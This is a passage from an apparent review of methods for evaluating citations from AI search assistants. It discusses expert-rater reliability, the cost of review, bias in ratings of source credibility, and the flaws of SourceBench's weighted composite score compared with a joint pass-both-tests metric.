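Seo and colleagues report high agreement mainly on sorting questions and sources into categories and on comparing answers with pages. They also asked ten specialists per subject to rate how suitable each type of source was for that subject, and the median intraclass correlation was 0.958. That figure is the reliability of the ten specialists' average rating. By the formula for averaged ratings, it corresponds to about 0.70 for a single specialist, which is respectable but leaves room for disagreement.

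Expert review is also expensive. Einarsson and colleagues paid about €10.45 per reviewed answer, or roughly €5,800 for 551 reviews. At that rate, reviewing each of the 112,000 answers in the audit by Seo and colleagues once would cost about €1.2 million. In an audit of that size, people can realistically label only a sample of the citations.

Political views can affect which sources people trust. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers, who had studied European affairs, might seem pro-EU. The reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance. The flags could reflect a fair judgment of a partisan outlet, the reviewers' own views, or both.

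The researchers asked reviewers to apply editorial criteria and ignore the position an answer took. They also compared the flags with a national survey. The most heavily flagged outlets tended to have right-leaning, nationalist audiences, and relatively few people considered them politically independent. The public's view of the outlets' independence lends some support to the reviewers' flags, but an audience's politics can't show whether a page is accurate. Having opponents and supporters of EU membership rate the same pages would be a better test.

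Published lists have the same problem. Vykopal and colleagues warn that MBFC's ratings include judgments about reliability and political orientation that may reflect regional or cultural biases. Those judgments are also harder to notice in a list, because researchers receive them as ready-made numbers.

### The case for and against a single score

A single score makes systems easier to rank and can stop a developer from improving one quality at the expense of another. For example, it could show how close GPT-5 and Claude Haiku are, which neither failure rate shows alone. If failures of fidelity and suitability were unrelated within each model, about 53% of GPT-5's citations and 61% of Claude Haiku's would pass both checks.

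How the score combines the ratings matters a great deal. Credible groundedness requires a claim to pass both tests, so a famous website cannot make up for a lack of support. SourceBench instead uses a weighted average, in which strengths can offset weaknesses:

combined score = 100 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + sum of the other five] / 47.5

Under this formula, a page full of false claims that gets 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else scores 87.4. That is higher than the average for every system in the study except GPT-5, which scored 89.1. Such a page is probably rare, because the content ratings tend to rise and fall together, but it should not score so highly on a measure of source quality. GPT-5 came first overall although it ranked sixth of 12 for relevance.

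The weights are also a choice. Ownership, author and domain authority together make up almost a third of the total. These three ratings are correlated, so a well-known institution gets credit for much the same quality three times. A reader who cares mainly about accuracy would choose different weights and might get a different ranking.

Requiring claims to pass both tests avoids these problems, but the joint score doesn't show why claims failed. A credible groundedness of 70% could mean that the assistant misreads good sources, reads poor ones correctly, or relies on sites that nobody has rated. A developer would fix the first by improving how the model uses its sources, the second by improving the search, and the third by finding better ratings. The joint score is therefore most useful alongside separate figures for support, source quality and unrated sites.
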